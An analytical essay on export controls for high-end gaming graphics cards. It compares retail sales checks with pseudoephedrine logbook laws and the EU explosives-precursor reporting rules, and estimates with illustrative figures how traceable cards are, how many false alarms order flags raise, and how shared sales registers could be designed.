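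A board partner could repeat the Virginia test with records it already has. Suppose MSI collected the serial numbers of 200 RTX 5090s on sale in Shenzhen, half from before American shops tightened their checks and half from after. If MSI had sold 40 of the earlier hundred to American distributors but only 20 of the later hundred, the checks might have helped. The steep rise in American prices in 2026 could also explain the difference, because it gave traders a reason to buy elsewhere.

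### Cold medicines and logbooks

Micro Center now controls sales of RTX 5090s much like American states controlled sales of some cold medicines, which contain an ingredient that illegal laboratories use to make methamphetamine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of the ingredient a customer could buy, usually to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. Shops had to keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most of the states also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of purchasers.

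The laws started on different dates, so Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared the change in a state whose law had just taken effect with the change over the same months in states that did not yet have one. A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the laws' effect, because the number of laboratories was already falling.

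The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36%, or about five a month in an average state. The drop was 32% for the smallest laboratories and 54% for those that could make between two and eight ounces at a time. The 22% drop for larger ones could have been chance. Total production capacity fell by about 26%. *Drugs and Crime in the US* (D'Este 2015), a preliminary paper, found a similar drop of 37% in the number of laboratories.

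But people don't seem to have used less methamphetamine. Dobkin and colleagues found no significant change in positive drug tests at workplaces or hospitals, or in arrests for possessing or selling the class of drugs that includes it. Its price did not clearly rise, and its purity did not fall. They attribute this to supply from elsewhere, especially Mexico, making up the difference. The US Drug Enforcement Administration had estimated that smaller domestic laboratories supplied only about 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. Closing laboratories still had benefits, because the laboratories produce toxic waste, and D'Este also found that property and violent crime fell by 8 to 16%.

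Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* summarises a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The number of laboratory incidents fell steeply in the mid-2000s, then began to rise again, partly because of "smurfing". An organiser sends many straw buyers, known as smurfs, to buy small, legal amounts and then combines them.

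Stopping a trader from buying gaming cards in American shops might not leave Chinese AI developers with less computing power, as closing a laboratory might not reduce drug use. The developers might instead get cards from another country, smuggled data-centre chips or Chinese chips. Gaming cards may also be a minor source of computing power, just as the small laboratories were a minor source of drugs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought even a large stockpile of gaming cards would add only about a fifth to the computing power of China's own chips.

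A monthly limit is also weaker for graphics cards than for cold medicine, because cards last. A drug laboratory uses up its ingredients, so the limit restricts its output for as long as it relies on the same buyers. Someone who buys one RTX 5090 a month has 12 working cards after a year, so the limit makes a cluster slower to build but does not cap its final size. However, the cards' high price makes straw buyers riskier to use. An organiser loses a few dollars if a straw buyer keeps a box of cold medicine but about $7,000 if one keeps an RTX 5090, so a card trader has to choose straw buyers more carefully.

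The logbooks caused a measurement problem that would also arise with cards. Some police departments visited people whose names kept appearing in them, which probably made laboratories easier to find. In an example from Dobkin and colleagues, the number of laboratories halves but each becomes 10% more likely to be discovered, so police find 45% fewer and the figures understate the improvement. Better sales records could similarly lead to more smuggling cases in a year when fewer cards left the country, which makes the number of prosecutions a poor measure of success.

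### Europe's duty to report

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019) controls chemicals that people can use to make explosives. Since February 2021 it has barred the general public from buying the most dangerous ones above set concentrations, although countries may license some purchases. A business can buy them if it needs them for its work. The seller has to check the identity of the business's representative, the company's details and the intended use, decide whether that use fits the business, and keep the information for 18 months. The seller needn't repeat the check within a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones.

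Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions to a national contact point within 24 hours. Warning signs include customers who can't plausibly explain what the chemicals are for, want unusual quantities, refuse to show identification or insist on paying with a lot of cash. Most of these would also be reasonable warning signs in a bulk order of graphics cards.

The duty covers attempted as well as completed purchases. A similar rule for gaming cards would fill an important gap in the American system. A distributor that refuses a suspicious order for 200 RTX 5090s does not have to report it, and the next distributor the buyer tries will not know about it. If distributors had to report such attempts, BIS could recognise the buyer when a second report came in.

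Europe's model customer statement also goes further than Micro Center's form, which binds only the first buyer. Under the European statement, a business promises to supply the chemical to another customer only if that customer makes a similar declaration.

It is unclear how well the European system works. The regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by 2 February 2026. The Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) described the evaluation as still under way in November 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have published the result.

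The best available evidence is the European Commission's 2018 evaluation of an earlier version of the law, which applied from 2014. According to the evaluation, a shop's report helped German police stop an attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt in 2015, and several other reports also helped prevent attacks. But the number of reports varied greatly between countries, some sellers barely knew about the duty to report, and the Commission had too few statistics to measure the law's overall effect.

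The evaluation also describes how some buyers got round the controls by falsely claiming to need the chemicals for work, while others varied the time, method and quantity of their purchases to avoid attention. Under the earlier law, some countries let the public buy certain chemicals if the shop registered the sale. Investigators often discovered after an attack that the attackers had registered at several places under their real names. Most of these countries had no system for checking the registers regularly, so nobody connected the purchases in time.

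A sales register that is read only afterwards is more useful against card smugglers than against suicide attackers, because a trader usually hopes to stay in business and so has more reason to fear a later investigation. Prosecutors say ALX Solutions, the California company in the 2025 smuggling case, exported chips for almost three years, which was long enough for investigators to act on old records. Cards also have serial numbers, which chemicals lack. But suspicious card buyers are harder to spot, because a private customer who asks for an RTX 5090 is probably a gamer, while one who asks for a banned chemical already looks suspicious.

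### The traceable share

How many cards could investigators trace to their present owner through sales records? A rough estimate multiplies three shares:

**Traceable share = share of cards from covered sellers × share of those sales that tie a serial number to a verified buyer × share of those cards still with that buyer**

Suppose covered sellers, meaning those that follow the recording rules, handle 30% of cards and properly record 80% of their sales, and 70% of the buyers in those recorded sales still have the card. The traceable share of cards is then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17%.

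All three inputs are invented. Jon Peddie Research estimates total graphics-card shipments, but that total doesn't show how many were RTX 5090s, how many of those went through American shops or how many tills scanned the serial number. The calculation is useful mainly for comparing possible improvements:

| Change | Calculation | Traceable share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 17% |
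| Covered sellers record every sale properly | 0.3 × 1 × 0.7 | 21% |
| No buyer resells the card | 0.3 × 0.8 × 1 | 24% |
| Every seller in the world is covered | 1 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 56% |

Coverage matters most because it is the lowest of the three factors. Doubling any factor would double the traceable share, but only coverage is low enough to double. With coverage at 30%, the traceable share could not exceed 30% even with perfect records and no resale. A single chain that improves its form therefore makes little difference to the total, although its records may be valuable when one of its cards turns up.

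American law alone would not cover every seller. If American shops and PC builders sold 40% of the world's RTX 5090s and three-quarters of those sales were covered, coverage would be 30%, as in the example. Covering every American sale would raise the traceable share only from 17% to 22%.

Resale gradually makes the records less useful. If a tenth of the remaining first owners sold their cards each year, 73% would still have them after three years and 53% after six. With the other inputs unchanged, the traceable share after six years would be about 13%. Resale markets can become large, as the market for second-hand guns has. The US National Academies cite a 1997 estimate of about two million second-hand gun transactions a year, or 30 to 40% of all gun transactions. That percentage is a share of transactions rather than of guns that have changed hands, so it can't simply replace the 70% in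 the formula.

The law can also require records of resales. Massachusetts requires people to report every transfer of a firearm to the state police. A similar rule for graphics cards would let investigators follow a card to its second owner, but it would be a heavy burden to place on sales of a computer part. People who sell to smugglers would also be the most likely to ignore it.

The 17% is also too high for smuggled cards, because smugglers can choose where they buy. Suppose only 10% of their cards come from covered sellers, and those sellers still record 80% of the sales properly. Since the buyer no longer has the card, the third factor here is the chance that the person on record exported it or can say who received it. If that chance is 50%, records would provide a useful lead for 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%, of smuggled cards.

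Even if only 4% of cards can be traced, that could be enough to expose a large operation. If investigators read the serial numbers of 100 cards from the same smuggler, they would have a 98% chance of getting at least one useful lead, compared with 34% for ten cards. These figures assume that each card's chance of being traceable is independent of the others'. If the smuggler got the whole batch from one distributor that kept no serial numbers, every trace would stop at that distributor.

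### False alarms

Sellers can also use sales records to spot and question an unusual order before the cards leave the country. But smugglers are probably a small minority of customers, so most of the customers a warning system stops will be honest.

Suppose sellers make 100,000 sales, 1% of them to people who will divert the cards. A red flag catches 60% of these sales but also goes off for 5% of honest ones. The inputs are again invented. The calculation runs as follows:

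- There are 1,000 diverted sales, and the flag catches 600.
- There are 99,000 honest sales, and the flag wrongly picks out 4,950.
- Staff have to look into 5,550 sales, and about one in nine involves diversion.

The flag is 12 times as likely to go off for a smuggler as for an honest customer, but there are 99 times as many honest customers, so most of the customers it flags are honest. Sales staff should therefore treat it as a reason to ask questions, not as proof. Staff will also miss 400 diverted sales.

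If each check costs $100, the total is $555,000, or $925 for each diverted sale the flag catches. This may be reasonable when one card costs $7,000. But if only one sale in a thousand involves diversion, the same flag produces 60 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, and the cost rises to about $8,400 for each diverted sale caught. Nobody knows the real diversion rate for RTX 5090s, so it is hard to tell whether a given check is worth its cost.

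The simplest flag is the size of the order. A low threshold catches more smugglers but sends far more honest customers for a check. The example above could represent a threshold of five cards. The other rows use invented rates too:

| Flag orders of at least | Diverted sales caught | Honest sales wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 cards | 800 | 14,850 | 5% |
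| 5 cards | 600 | 4,950 | 11% |
| 10 cards | 400 | 990 | 29% |
| 50 cards | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The lower the threshold, the more checks it takes to find each additional diverted sale. Lowering it from 50 cards to ten takes about four extra checks per additional sale, from ten to five about 21, and from five to two about 50. At $100 a check, that last reduction costs around $5,000 per additional diverted sale, and most of those sales would involve only a few cards.

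Counting sales instead of cards also undervalues the highest threshold. If the 100 diverted orders of 50 or more cards contained 100 cards each, they would total 10,000 cards. If the other 900 diverted orders averaged eight cards each, they would total 7,200. Flagging only the orders of 50 or more would then catch a tenth of the diverted sales but about 58% of the diverted cards.

A single threshold is also the same for every customer, whatever they normally buy. The European rule about orders that differ from a customer's past purchases would suit distributors better, because they have the order history to apply it, but it would not help with new customers.

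### Why splitting an order works

Traders can adapt to a threshold once they know or guess it. If distributors question orders of ten or more cards, someone who wants 200 can place 23 orders of nine or fewer. A distributor could notice this by adding up each customer's purchases over a month, but not if the trader placed each order with a different distributor.

Order splitting also makes the flag less reliable over time. At the ten-card threshold, the sellers in the example catch 400 diverted sales and wrongly flag 990 honest ones. If the smugglers behind half of those 400 sales learn to split their orders, the sellers catch only 200 but still wrongly flag 990. The share of flags that are right drops from 29% to 17%, and staff may start to take them less seriously.

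Lowering the threshold to five would force the trader to place 50 orders of four, which takes more work and creates more chances for a mistake. But it would also bring back thousands of false alarms. The sellers would do better to find out what the customer had bought from their competitors.

### Separate records or a shared register?

American pharmacies already share sales records for cold medicines through the National Precursor Log Exchange, one of the electronic tracking systems that GAO's *Domestic Meth Labs* covers. The system can block a purchase if the customer has reached the limit at other pharmacies.

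A register for gaming cards could work in much the same way. Before completing the sale, the seller would enter the customer's identity, the serial numbers and the number of cards. The system would add the order to the customer's recent purchases elsewhere and show the seller whether the total was high enough to require more questions. In the 200-card example, the second nine-card order would take the customer past the ten-card threshold.

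A less intrusive alternative would be an index that stores only each card's serial number and the name of the shop that sold it. An investigator who found a card in Shenzhen could look up the shop and then use a legal demand to get the buyer's name. The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | Separate shop records | Serial-number index | Full shared register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the shop that sold a card | Ask the manufacturer, then the distributor | One search | One search |
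| Finding the buyer | Ask the shop | Ask the shop | One search |
| Noticing split orders | Only within one seller | Only within one seller | Across all members |
| Personal data in a central database | None | None | Every buyer's identity and purchases |
| What a thief could learn | One seller's customers | Which shop sold which card | Who bought expensive cards, and perhaps where they live |

The full register's main advantage is therefore that it can add up orders. It would also count sales and show how many had a serial number attached, which would replace some of the invented figures above. But it would not make a resold card easier to trace unless owners reported the resale, and it would cover foreign shops only if they joined.

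Straw buyers would remain a problem. A shared log can stop one person from buying cold medicine at ten pharmacies, but not ten people from each buying a legal amount. Likewise, a register of graphics card sales would not stop ten students from each buying one RTX 5090. The register could be checked for shared phone numbers, payment cards or delivery addresses, but this would cause more false alarms for families and student housing.

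Entering the sales would be cheap. If each took two minutes of staff time at $50 an hour, entering 100,000 sales would cost about $167,000, or $1.67 each. Building the system, connecting it to every seller's software and correcting mistakes would probably cost much more. These costs would burden small shops most, and a shop that didn't join the register could attract customers who didn't want to give their names. A voluntary register would therefore tend to miss the sales that investigators most wanted to see.

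An independent operator could protect distributors' customer lists by keeping the entries secret and returning only a warning that a customer's total was unusually high. The distributor would still learn that the customer was buying elsewhere, but not from whom or at what price.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the register would contain the names of many thousands of people who had done nothing except buy a gaming card. Replacing their driving-licence numbers with scrambled codes would help only if the operator also used a secret key. Without one, a thief with a single gaming card could scramble every possible California licence number in under a second and see which matched the codes in the register, since each number has one letter and seven digits, giving 260 million possibilities.

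The operator would also have to decide how long to keep the data. Thirty days might be enough to notice split orders, but even Europe's 18 months would be too short to trace many cards. A shop that sold an RTX 4090 in October 2022 could have deleted the buyer's details by May 2024, when the card might still have had years of use left.

A combination of the last two designs would suit these different needs. A full register could cover only distributors' sales to businesses, which should include most large orders and involve less personal data. Shops could keep individual customers' names and send only serial numbers to the index. A trader could still collect cards one at a time through straw buyers, but ordinary gamers' names would not enter a central database.
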